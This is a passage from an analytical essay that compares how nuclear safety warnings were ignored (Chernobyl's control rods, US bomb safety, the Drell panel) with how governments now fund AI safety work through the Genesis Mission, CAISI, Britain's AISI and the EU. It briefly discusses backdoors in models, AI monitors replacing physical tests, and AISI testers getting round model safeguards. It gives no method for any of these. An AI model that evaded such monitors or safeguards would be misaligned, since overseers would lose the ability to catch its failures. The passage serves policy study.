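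The rods meant to shut the reactor down also had a fault. A length of graphite hung below the part of each rod that absorbed neutrons. When operators pulled a rod all the way out, water filled the bottom of its channel. As the rod came back down, the graphite pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core briefly sped up. A rod took 18 seconds to go in fully. Later research showed that if operators left the equivalent of only seven rods in the core, an emergency shutdown would speed up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

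An accident at Leningrad's first unit released radioactive material on 30 November 1975 and was the first serious warning about the reactor design. The staff had been running the reactor with too few control rods in the core, as the staff at Chernobyl would in 1986. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel, and nobody told the people running the other plants the real cause. The ministry responsible for the design set up a commission in May 1976, and the Kurchatov Institute, which supervised the reactor's science, proposed an additional, faster shutdown system, but no plant got one until after the Chernobyl accident.

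At the end of 1983, engineers discovered the rod fault while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl's fourth, which later exploded. The reactors' scientific supervisors warned that an emergency shutdown might add to the reaction, and that a fuller analysis would probably reveal other dangers. The start-up teams proposed redesigning the rods and limiting the number that operators could withdraw completely. The chief designer told every RBMK plant that such a limit was coming, but it never came, and the matter was apparently forgotten.

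The designers had therefore told some others about the fault. But their notice did not change the operating instructions, where a shift operator might have seen a warning. Operators had to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but they thought this rule was meant to spread power evenly. They did not know that breaking it could make an emergency shutdown dangerous. The computer that calculated the figure was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce it.

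No independent body asked what had happened to the promised limit. Until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. In 1975 the authorities approved a safety report for Chernobyl's third and fourth units that listed no breaches of Soviet safety rules. Shteynberg's commission later found breaches of nine articles in one set of rules alone.

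### From operator error to design

On 26 April 1986, staff at Chernobyl's fourth reactor were testing whether a turbine could still power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. The reactor's power fell far below the planned level. The staff withdrew nearly all the control rods to raise it, then began the test at less than a third of the planned power. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded. About thirty people died within months, and radioactive material spread across much of Europe.

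Four months later, Soviet scientists told a meeting in Vienna that the staff had broken a series of rules in an extremely unlikely combination. They did not mention the rod fault, which the designers had known about since 1983. The advisory group found their explanation plausible, and the two sides jointly prepared the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). Analysts in other countries then tried to reproduce the accident on computers, using incomplete data. Within about a year, some had found it hard to match the speed of the surge with steam alone and suggested that the rods had contributed. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987.

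In 1992 the group withdrew several of its charges against the operators. No rule had prohibited running the reactor at low power or using all eight main pumps at once. The chief engineer had approved switching off the emergency cooling system, and the procedures required staff to block one of the automatic shutdown signals. The group now put more emphasis on the reactor's design and on a regulator too weak to resist pressure for production. It still criticised the operators, especially for changing the test on the spot, and said nobody knew for certain what had started the surge. Anatoly Dyatlov, who had supervised the test and gone to prison for his part in the accident, also disputed parts of the revised account in Nuclear Engineering International.

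Soviet officials announced the main repairs less than a month and a half after the accident, and added others later:

| | Before the accident | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of rods (or equivalent) in the core | 15 | 30 |
| How often the computer recalculated this number | every 15 minutes | every 5 minutes |
| Time for the rods to go in fully | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Separate fast shutdown system | none | 24 rods, in about 2.5 seconds |
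| Lowest power for steady running | no limit | 700 megawatts |

They could move so quickly because, according to Shteynberg's commission, engineers already knew about every fault in the shutdown system and had proposed remedies. The research revealed the rod fault more than two years before the accident. That was early enough to act on, at least for reactors already in service, but the people who knew about the fault could not make anyone act.

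### Keeping bombs safe in fires and crashes

The United States also neglected warnings about its nuclear weapons. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs. One went through most of the steps that normally lead to an explosion. According to the National Security Archive, engineers at Sandia, the government laboratory that does much of the engineering for US nuclear weapons, concluded that a single switch in the "safe" position had prevented a catastrophe. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons also crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, and both accidents scattered plutonium.

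In March 1968 Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, limited the acceptable chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident such as a fire or crash. There had been too few accidents to test whether weapons met the second limit. The Pentagon later publicly listed 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. This is enough to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the chance per accident was below about one in 11. Engineers therefore had to study how weapons behaved in fires and crashes, and design them to fail safely.

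By 1972 Sandia had developed a safety system for this purpose, and new bombs began to carry it in 1977. Older weapons were harder to deal with. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice-president of Sandia, wrote to the AEC that seven types of weapon carried by aircraft needed to be modified or retired. Fowler and his colleague Robert Peurifoy argued that nobody could any longer assume these weapons would not explode in a fire, though they did not claim that an explosion was certain. They illustrated their briefings with a board of burned and crushed weapon parts.

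William Stevens, who led Sandia's nuclear safety department, later wrote that Washington responded with "mostly delaying actions". Burr (2014) reports that some officials were indignant that a laboratory would criticise its own products, and that a senior Pentagon official replied, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe." Some Sandia managers also resisted, because a recall would suggest that the laboratory had been wrong for years. Peurifoy kept trying, and more than 5,000 people were briefed before the last of the weapons he considered unsafe in an accident came off alert, according to a tribute to him by the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019).

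### The Drell panel

In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford, to examine the problem. An earlier review had found that in 1973 engineers had identified ways to make the stockpile safer, but that the government did not begin modifying weapons until 1984. The public part of the physicists' report to the committee, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), explains much of the delay. The programme that paid for modifications had a limited budget and gave priority to making new weapons. Officials expected these to replace the old weapons soon, so they saw little point in modifying the old ones. The replacements came late, and the old weapons stayed in service unmodified.

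Pentagon policy itself also put military requirements first, calling for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements". Burr recounts that in the 1980s safety experts wanted a safer warhead for the Navy's Trident missile. The Navy overruled them because the new warhead would have been heavier, which would have meant a shorter range or fewer warheads on each missile.

The bodies that reviewed safety were poorly placed to object. The armed service that used a weapon always chaired the group that judged its safety, and most members were officers of that service or civilians who reported to it. A one-star admiral chaired another committee whose members included two-star officers, which the panel called a "career threatening" conflict of interest. The Energy Department's top weapons job had been vacant, or filled only temporarily, for more than three years. The panel wanted the burden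 of proof in a dispute to fall on those who said a weapon was safe, the opposite of NASA's later practice with Columbia.

The panel worried most about a short-range missile carried by bombers that waited on runways, ready to take off within minutes. Experts had questioned its safety since 1974, because a fire or a collision on the ground might scatter plutonium or, less probably, set off a nuclear explosion. In May 1990 the Washington Post reported the problem. Energy Department officials then told a Senate committee that all the weapons were safe, but testimony from the heads of the three weapons laboratories undercut that claim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990). In June Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, took the missile off the waiting bombers, and by the end of the year he had made its removal permanent in peacetime.

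Publicity may not fully explain the change. The Cold War was ending, so the Air Force gave up less by removing the missile in 1990 than it would have in 1980. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took all the bombers off alert. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a 1995 brief by another campaign group, the Los Alamos Study Group, found that the retirement of old weapons had resolved most of the panel's concerns. The panel had also proposed teams of experts to challenge each weapon's design, who could take disagreements to the defence and energy secretaries. Retiring weapons did not create this kind of permanent scrutiny.

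### Sagan on closed organisations

The political scientist Scott Sagan used the same arsenal to test the two theories of accidents that the Columbia board consulted. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he wrote that he had expected the more optimistic theory to do better, because the United States had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. But he found a series of near-accidents in military records and interviews. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off, believing war had begun.

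Sagan also pointed out a danger in the 1968 crash in Greenland. The bomber had been circling an early-warning radar so that its crew could confirm any attack on the radar. If the plane had hit the radar, the loss of contact with both might have looked like an attack. The extra safeguard had created a new way for a false warning to occur, as Perrow's theory would predict.

Supporters of high-reliability theory saw military discipline as an advantage. Sagan argued that discipline also encouraged excessive loyalty, secrecy and distrust of outside experts, so commands had reasons to hide mistakes or describe them as successes, which kept other units from learning from them. None of these incidents led to a nuclear explosion, which defenders of the theory can cite in its favour, but the people in charge could not have known how close an incident had come to causing one if nobody reported it.

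Around 2001, Stevens wrote a history of Sandia's safety efforts and tried to keep it at the lowest level of classification so that other weapons specialists could read it. Sandia classified it at a higher level. He then wrote a shorter version, but the Energy Department raised the classification of that too. The National Security Archive published a censored copy of the history in 2022 and said it had requested the document eight years earlier.

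### A board that advises but cannot order

The factories that made the weapons had a similar problem. In October 1987 a House investigation blamed the Reagan administration's arms build-up for a "failed safety program" at these plants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Workers’ Lives Imperiled, House Panel Says*. The Energy Department regulated the plants itself and ran them through contractors. Sosson's *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026) explains that Congress created the Board in September 1988 because of growing concern about protecting workers and the public. The Board advises the energy secretary, who still both operates and regulates the plants.

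The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) should have five members, all experts in nuclear safety. The president appoints them and the Senate confirms them. The Board's staff have security clearances, and some work permanently at the main sites. The Board can inspect plants, hold hearings, demand documents and send formal recommendations to the secretary of energy, but it cannot issue a fine, set a binding rule or close a plant. The secretary may reject a recommendation but has to do so publicly, which makes recommendations harder to ignore. Employees and contractors can also take concerns to the Board instead of their own managers. The law excludes the safety of the weapons themselves from the Board's work, so the Board would not have settled Peurifoy's dispute.

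This arrangement has produced results, though often slowly. In 1994 the Board urged the department to deal with plutonium and other dangerous materials left in unstable forms when production stopped after the Cold War. The department agreed, but the work took far longer than the few years the Board had wanted. In 2009 the Board warned that an earthquake and fire at the Los Alamos plutonium building could expose people outside the site to far more radiation than the department's guideline allowed. The laboratory strengthened the building and removed combustible material. The Board issued another report on the building in October 2025, according to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025).

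In May 2018 the department issued an order that limited the Board's access to some buildings and to documents about decisions still under discussion. The Board objected that the law gave the department no such right. Congress largely sided with the Board in the defence authorisation act for 2020, which strengthened its right of access and made clear that its work covers the safety of workers on site. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) attributes most of an earlier decline in the Board's effectiveness to bad relations among its own members, although the Board has since fixed most of these problems.

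The same act restricted members from staying on after their terms ended, so the Board now depends on prompt appointments to keep going. It needs three members to make formal decisions, but fell to two in early 2025 when its former chair retired, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). Thomas Summers left in October at the end of his second term, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member, with a term that runs until October 2027 (Nuclear News, *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum*, 2025). The DNFSB's *Press Releases* list includes no announcement of a new member up to April 2026.

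ExchangeMonitor reported that before Summers left, he delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to require reports from the department. The inspectors are therefore still working. But The Spokesman-Review, citing GAO, reported that after a year with fewer than three members, the Board would lose its ability to issue formal recommendations and could offer only non-binding advice. The department never had to obey the recommendations, but it had to answer them in public. A president can therefore remove the Board's main source of influence by leaving seats empty, without asking Congress to abolish it.

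### When secrecy is justified

Some safety findings are dangerous to publish. A report on how a weapon might go off in a fire could help someone who wanted to start such a fire, and a report on how a sailor might launch a missile without permission could give a sailor the idea. Stevens later wanted more specialists to read his history, but in 1961 he had worried that soldiers' training manuals contained too much about how weapons worked. He recommended sending the manuals to fewer people and leaving out unnecessary detail.

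Secret reviews can also succeed. One found that a crew member might be able to cause an unauthorised launch of the Navy's Polaris missile. The Navy proposed a remedy, but Richard Shay, an AEC official, thought it inadequate, and Walske, his ally in the Pentagon, agreed. The Navy had to make changes that cost millions of dollars, and Shay got a pay rise. Shay had access to the secret information but worked for a different agency, and Walske had enough authority to insist on the changes.

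Peurifoy's experience shows why clearances only partly solve the problem. Thousands of people with access heard his warning, but most of them worked for the organisations whose plans it threatened. There are few experts on nuclear weapons outside the laboratories and the armed forces, and a cleared reviewer whose advice is ignored cannot lawfully take the details to a newspaper. The Drell panel reduced this problem by putting its assessment of particular weapons in a classified section of its report and publishing its criticism of the budget priorities, the committees and the delay. Readers learned which officials had failed to act without learning how to exploit a weapon's faults. The panel also proposed a permanent committee of outside experts, which a British minister described to Parliament as similar to Britain's own (Hansard's *Nuclear Weapon Safety*).

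### Democracy or openness?

One might blame the Soviet Union's political system for Chernobyl. Its citizens had no free press or independent courts through which to challenge the designers, and no opposition party to take up their cause. But US officials also left serious warnings unanswered, and for longer. The dispute over emergency cooling in civilian reactors gives a useful third case, because it took place in the same country as the dispute over weapons and began under the same agency:

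| Hazard | Warning | Main response | What came just before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling in US reactors | Late 1970 | June 1971 | Press reports |
| RBMK control rods | Late 1983 | From mid-1986 | The Chernobyl accident |
| Missile on US bombers | 1974 | June 1990 | Press reports and a Senate hearing |

Both US cases happened in a democracy, so democracy alone cannot explain why one response took about seven months and the other 16 years. Openness is a better explanation. The AEC hid its cooling tests at first, but reactors needed public licences, and opponents could question its experts under oath, whereas the Air Force loaded its bombers without public hearings. Cost is another possible explanation, since the new cooling rules only made a few plants reduce their power slightly, while modifying or replacing weapons was expensive. But taking the missile off the waiting bombers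 required no new technology, and Cheney did it within weeks of the press reports.

Other cases also suggest that openness about accidents can occur without democracy and is not guaranteed by it. Britain was a democracy when its government withheld the full official inquiry report on the 1957 Windscale reactor fire, which stayed secret for thirty years. The Soviet Union set up Shteynberg's commission in February 1990, after the government had loosened censorship but before the country had held a national election among competing parties. The commission contradicted the official Soviet account given in Vienna.

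Democracy still made a difference once the facts became public. In the United States, reporters could publish the warning, senators could summon the laboratory directors, and Congress could appoint its own panel. Soviet engineers who disagreed with the chief designer had no comparable institutions to turn to. But Congress had controlled the weapons budget throughout the 16 years of delay, and voters could not press it to fund the repairs because they did not know about them.

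## What government AI programmes fund today

Governments publish far more about their civilian AI programmes than they ever did about nuclear weapons. Anyone can look up the Genesis Mission's list of research problems or the cost of the US office that tests AI models. Outsiders can therefore apply the tests of resources, timing, power and survival while the programmes are still young. Defence programmes are harder to judge because armed forces and intelligence agencies keep much of their AI work secret.

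### The Genesis Mission's money

The Genesis Mission aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. It is building a shared platform that connects researchers to AI models, supercomputers, government data and automated laboratories. Its head is Darío Gil, the Department of Energy's under secretary for science and a former director of IBM Research.

In July 2026 the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) listed contributions from more than 15 agencies but did not break down the total. The contributions include grants, datasets and the use of research facilities, so it is unclear how much of the $5 billion is new money. On the same day the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in promised support from outside partners. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, the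 mission expects these partners to provide computing power, expertise or free use of AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have signed agreements.

In December 2025 the department awarded $320 million in grants, mainly for the platform and for new scientific models. It chose 278 research projects in July 2026. On 8 October it added 12 larger ones, worth $159 million over three years, and six small ones. UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*, citing *Science News*, puts the first year's total at $434 million for 297 project grants, most of which last nine months. The Institute for Progress found that most of the money for the platform and the projects came from the department's ordinary research budget. A 2025 spending law provided some of the rest.

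### A list of 33 problems

The mission's first list of problems, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, had 26 entries. Two titles mentioned safety, and both concerned nuclear work. One was "Delivering Nuclear Energy that is Faster, Safer, Cheaper", and the other was about removing red tape and ensuring safety in the nuclear enterprise. In July 2026 the government published a longer list, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, which had 33 challenges from many agencies but no longer included the title about red tape.

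None of the 33 challenges is about the safety of AI itself, such as why AI models make dangerous mistakes, how to tell whether a model has hidden behaviour that its developers would not want, or how to keep control of a system that acts on its own. Several would use AI against other hazards: to look for the causes of childhood disease among thousands of poorly understood chemicals, speed up the treatment of radioactive waste, detect new pathogens and trace nuclear material to its source. GAO's auditors refused to count the equivalent work in the nanotechnology budget, which used nanotechnology against other hazards, as risk research.

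The closest to an exception is the "Software Understanding for National Security" challenge. Its sponsors want tools that can determine what a program will do in all conditions, even when its source code is missing. They mention the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faulty software killed patients in the 1980s. Such tools might one day help with AI, but the challenge is about older software and software bought from outside suppliers, and AI agents would do much of the analysis. AI models are also hard to check this way because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training rather than on instructions a person wrote.

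The challenge on biological threats is another borderline case. It includes better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop someone who had used AI to design a pathogen. That would reduce the harm from AI misuse without making any model safer.

The nuclear energy challenge shows how the multitask problem can enter a programme through its goals. Its goals are to build reactors at least twice as fast and to cut operating costs by more than half. The title also mentions safer reactors, but safety has no numerical target, only a general aim of reducing human error. A project leader could therefore meet every numerical target without improving safety.

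The Institute for Progress wanted the department to choose a handful of goals with measurable results, partly to win over Congress. It pointed out that the Manhattan Project had one goal, compared with the mission's 26. Clear targets would make it easier to hold the mission to account, but they would also make the multitask problem worse. The government has so far added challenges instead.

### When AI does the checking

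One could object that the Genesis Mission needs little AI safety research, because it mostly applies AI to science and private companies build the most capable models. A program that predicts the strength of an alloy will not escape human control, and making the alloy will usually reveal a wrong prediction.

This is a good argument for many of the projects, but it is weaker where AI takes over some of the checking. One of the weapons challenges would use AI to monitor production for anomalies and so "significantly reduce the need for extensive qualification testing" of materials for nuclear weapons. Another would shorten the design and certification of weapon parts from years to months. The nuclear energy challenge would use AI to help license, design and operate reactors, in partnership with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

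Suppose a physical test catches 95 per cent of defective parts and an AI monitor catches 90 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, using both lets through one defective part in 200. Replacing the test with the monitor lets through one in ten. The monitor could still be worth having if it is much cheaper or catches defects that the test cannot, but someone must first find out how often it fails and whether it misses the same parts as other checks. Before the Semiscale tests, the AEC similarly trusted its computer models of emergency cooling without this kind of check.

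The challenges do include precautions. Weapons experts remain responsible for the most serious judgements, and AI systems must record how they reached a design. In the terms used for reactors, these are mostly assurance and compliance. They set out how a project should handle the AI it has, but finding out how far an expert can trust the record would take research, which everyone could use.

### What the awards study

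A project can study AI safety even if no challenge requires it, so the awards need a separate check. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* describes all 12 of the large October awards, and none is about AI safety. They cover fusion, geothermal energy, rare-earth metals, enzymes, RNA, microchips, particle physics, quantum computers, magnets, running accelerators (two projects), and software for supercomputers. The software project includes using AI to verify scientific software.

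Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission Awards to Accelerate AI Integration Across PNNL Science Mission* gives the subjects of the 16 July projects that the laboratory leads. Again, none is about AI safety, although one would monitor a molten-salt reactor and another would make decisions about the power grid more reliable. MeriTalk also mentions a project from the July round at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory on storing nuclear waste safely.

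The October awards and the Pacific Northwest projects total 28, about 9 per cent of the 297. If they were a random sample, finding no AI safety projects among them would suggest, with 95 per cent confidence, that such projects make up less than about 10 per cent of the total, which could still be more than two dozen. The sample is not random, since one laboratory leads more than half of the projects in it. The call for proposals also had 21 topics, only 17 of which came from the list of challenges, and work on the reliability of AI would fit most naturally under the other four. The evidence therefore suggests that AI safety is not one of the mission's stated priorities, but does not establish that nobody in the mission studies it.

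The Genesis Mission also does poorly on the tests of timing and power. In December 2025 Gil told a House committee that scientists could already give a question to a system that would book supercomputer time, analyse the results and start an experiment. Members asked him about the dangers of AI agents that act without limits. FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals* quotes him as saying that the one way he could see the mission failing was "that we don't move fast enough". He promised to do a tremendous amount to protect what the mission creates, but this promise concerned security rather than safety.

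Gil meets the directors of all 17 national laboratories every week to review progress. According to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission RFA FAQs* (2026), small projects must pass a review to move on to a larger grant, and projects that fail the review end there. The Pacific Northwest laboratory describes the purpose of the first phase as finding out whether AI speeds up discovery, improves predictions or experiments, or yields new insights. Adding a question about how the AI failed would take little extra work, because the teams will have just spent nine months watching it.

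The mission's language has become more ambitious than its projects. The Department of Energy called the AI in its October awards "Super Intelligence" (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026). The projects include a simulation of a fusion device and a larger database of RNA structures, which are far from the superintelligence Katzke and Futerman had in mind. The phrase also appears in the name of the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead in October 2026. The force has 120 days to report, so it is too early to judge it by results.

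### CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Department of Commerce, is the US government's main office for studying the risks of advanced AI. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary renamed it and told it to focus more on national security and foreign AI.

Published figures for the budget of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) range from $10 million to $27 million, largely because they measure different things. According to the Institute for Progress, Congress allowed CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year. A government technology fund also lent it $10 million for 2025 and 2026, which brings the 2026 total to about $15 million. The president requested $27 million for 2027, including a base of $11 million and another $16 million for faster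 testing of new models and more work on Chinese ones.

The words "up to" make CAISI's appropriation a ceiling, whereas the genome ethics law set a minimum. CAISI's parent agency could therefore spend less without breaching a minimum. The loan was also temporary, so if Congress only repeats the 2026 appropriation, CAISI will have about a third less to spend. For comparison, the Department of Energy is spending $20 million to launch a Genesis fellowship for 100 doctoral students.

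The Institute for Progress estimated what CAISI would need to do everything that the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigns to it. It assumed that a technical expert costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, and worked out how many people each task would take:

| Task | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
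| Monitor AI progress and run the evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Share findings and work with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Total for these tasks | $52 million |
| Total with management, support, contracts and computing | up to $84 million |

The estimate for computing is surprisingly low, at 8 per cent of staff and overhead costs, or less than $6 million a year. That may be enough to test finished models, but it would not pay for many experiments in which researchers train large models to see how dangerous behaviour develops.

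The institute campaigns for a bigger CAISI, and its figures depend on its judgement of how many people each task needs, though it consulted organisations that evaluate AI and compared its staffing figures with Britain's. It estimated that a minimal CAISI would cost $26 million, almost exactly what the president requested. That version could run basic evaluations and set basic standards but would lack the staff to work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on making AI more reliable.

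Most of CAISI's work is closer to assurance than to research. Its staff measure whether a particular model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Its work on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a model receives a certain trigger, is research in the full sense, because nobody yet has a dependable way to find them. CAISI considers this an open problem that many more people could work on.

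CAISI cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a release, and the Action Plan only makes recommendations to agencies. CAISI's existence also does not guarantee that the rest of the government is prepared. The institute reports that weeks after Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, the federal agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to it.

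### Research at DARPA and the National Science Foundation

US agencies also pay for work that fits the definition of safety research more closely. From 2017 DARPA ran a programme to make AI systems' decisions easier to explain. It has since funded research on defending these systems against deliberate deception, such as a sticker that makes an image-recognition system misread a road sign. In more recent DARPA programmes, researchers look for mathematical ways to predict when an AI system will work, and test whether an enemy could fool AI on the battlefield.

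DARPA's managers have a direct interest in this research because a weapon that misidentifies targets is useless to the armed forces. The work gets support because it helps the sponsor do its job, as health physics did in the Manhattan Project. Sponsors have much less reason to support research on harms outside their mission, such as the effects of a civilian chatbot on its users.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research at universities, started the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in 2023. Its first awards totalled $10.9 million, and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy supplied part of the programme's money. The Action Plan later called for DARPA, CAISI and NSF to work together on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control of AI systems, and resistance to attack. If CAISI gets only enough money for the minimal version, it will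 contribute little to that effort.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has gone further than the United States in making AI safety the main job of a public body. It set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The new name came with a stronger focus on crime and national security, but the institute still studies whether people could lose control of advanced AI. It has reported a budget of £66 million a year (nearly $90 million), about six times CAISI's 2026 budget.

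The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of the government's budget. That figure depends on what counts as the budget. If Britain's budget is taken to be its total public spending, around £1.3 trillion a year, the same share of the roughly $7 trillion that the US federal government spends would be about $350 million. Both figures are far above any proposal for CAISI.

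AISI does not build frontier models, the most capable AI models, so it avoids the conflict of interest that troubled the AEC. Its director has no launch date to meet and gains nothing from moving staff out of safety research. The institute can hire specialists, some from AI companies, and combine their knowledge with secret information that companies lack about weapons and cyberattacks. It can also publish tools, as it did in 2024 with Inspect, a free program for testing models.

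Leading companies let AISI test some models before release. In December 2025, AISI reported that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they had examined, though this was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to defeat the protections against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. Companies also run their own tests, so the comparison does not prove that AISI's tests caused the improvement, but the developers at least had capable outsiders looking for weaknesses.

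This arrangement's weaknesses are its timing and the testers' lack of power. Companies hand over a model after finishing most of the training, often with a launch in mind. The testers may have a few weeks, and the company decides how much access they get. They can report a serious problem to the company and the government, but neither the institute nor any British regulator can withhold a licence, because frontier models do not need one. Testers who depend on a company's goodwill for access to its next model also have some reason to be tactful. Babcock felt the same pressure when he decided not to insist on better measurements at Oak Ridge.

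AISI also funds outside research. Its Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when it announced its first 60 grants. Other governments, charities and companies contribute, including OpenAI, which promised £5.6 million. Sharing the cost lets a small public budget support more research. It also means that companies help pay for research that might embarrass them, so it matters that the institute, not its donors, chooses the projects.

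A second British body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. It is based on the idea that people don't need to understand an AI system if they can check what it proposes to do. To run an electricity grid, for example, engineers first write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise statement of what must never happen, such as a line carrying more current than it can bear. An AI system then proposes a plan for running the grid and supplies a proof that the plan respects those limits. A much simpler program checks the proof, and the operators use the plan only if the proof passes.

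The proof is only as reliable as the model of the grid. If the engineers leave out how a heatwave affects power lines, a plan can pass every check and still cause a blackout. The method therefore suits well-understood machinery better than open-ended tasks such as giving medical advice, where nobody can write down everything that must not happen. The work is an unusual case of a state paying to change how people design AI systems, as well as to test existing ones.

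### The European Union and China

The European Union has more legal power than Britain but less money reserved for AI safety. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act on the developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and restrict or withdraw the model from the market, a combination of powers that no other body described here has.

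In 2025 the EU's AI Office sought contractors for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, covering chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The EU also pays for relevant university research through its general science programmes, so its total spending is higher. In the same year, however, the Commission announced plans for a €20 billion fund to build very large AI computing centres. Officials who have the authority to withdraw a model but too few experts to examine it face the difficulty that NASA's safety panel described in buying spacecraft.

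In China it is hard to say what counts as AI safety spending, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A project labelled *anquan* may aim to prevent accidents, stop hackers or keep forbidden political content out of a chatbot. Companies must register public chatbots with the authorities and assess their *anquan* before launch. The state can therefore keep a model off the market, but it has used this power mainly to control content.

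Chinese institutions also study the dangers that concern AISI. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing extreme risks from AI in July 2025. It also develops its own large models, so it has a form of dual mandate. In February 2025 several universities and state-linked institutes formed the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country abroad. The association is a network of existing bodies and has not published a research budget. Chinese science agencies have also invited proposals on aligning large models, but there is no official figure for their total spending.

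### Comparing the programmes

The table gives the most recent public sums. Some are yearly budgets and others are totals for several years, so adding them together would be misleading:

| Programme | Public money | Focus on the safety of AI itself | Power over AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | $434 million in first-year project grants | none of 33 challenges | directs its own projects |
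| CAISI | about $15 million in 2026, including a loan | main task, mostly testing | voluntary testing |
| US National Science Foundation, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $10.9 million in first awards, partly from charity | all of it | none |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | main task, with security | voluntary testing |
| Alignment Project | £27 million in total, partly private | all of it | none |
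| Safeguarded AI | £59 million in total | all of it | none |
| EU AI Office, technical help | about €9 million in total | all of it | can fine developers and restrict models |
| China | no published total | unclear | can block public services |

Defence spending is the largest omission. The Pentagon tests AI before using it, and some of that testing surely leads to research, but the cost is spread across weapons programmes and secret budgets. If defence agencies spend heavily on AI safety, the CAISI row greatly understates the American effort. The results would still be of limited use to civilian developers without access to them.

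### Calls for a fixed share

Several groups of scientists have asked governments to reserve a share of AI research money for safety. In October 2023 Chinese and Western researchers met at Ditchley Park in England and called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and on governments to fund outside safety research in at least the same proportion. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues asked large companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. No government appears to have adopted such a minimum.

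A third is far more than the 5 per cent that Congress reserved for genome ethics. A third of the Genesis Mission's $434 million in project grants would be about $145 million, nearly ten times what CAISI had in 2026, while 5 per cent would be about $22 million. A third of the $5 billion in commitments would be about $1.7 billion.

One objection to a large minimum share for safety research is that too few researchers could spend the money well at first. The genome programme handled this problem by growing slowly and training new people, and a government could do the same by starting at 5 per cent and raising the share each year. A better objection is that much publicly funded AI work carries little risk. It would be strange for a project that predicts rainfall to spend a third of its budget on the dangers of its model. It would make more sense to calculate the share on the whole programme and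 spend the money where AI agents run experiments or replace safety checks.

Officials would also have to decide what qualifies as safety research. The descriptions of the Genesis challenges already include promises of "explainable", "trustworthy" or "auditable" AI in fields from reactors to new materials, so it would be easy to relabel that work as safety research.

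## Whether governments do better than private companies

People who want governments to run AI usually expect a public owner to take more care than a private one. Researchers can test this only where governments and companies do the same work under the same rules, as they do in American power stations, hospitals and waterworks. Records from these industries show how often operators broke a rule or had an accident, but rarely how much anyone spent on finding new hazards.

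### Public and private operators under the same law

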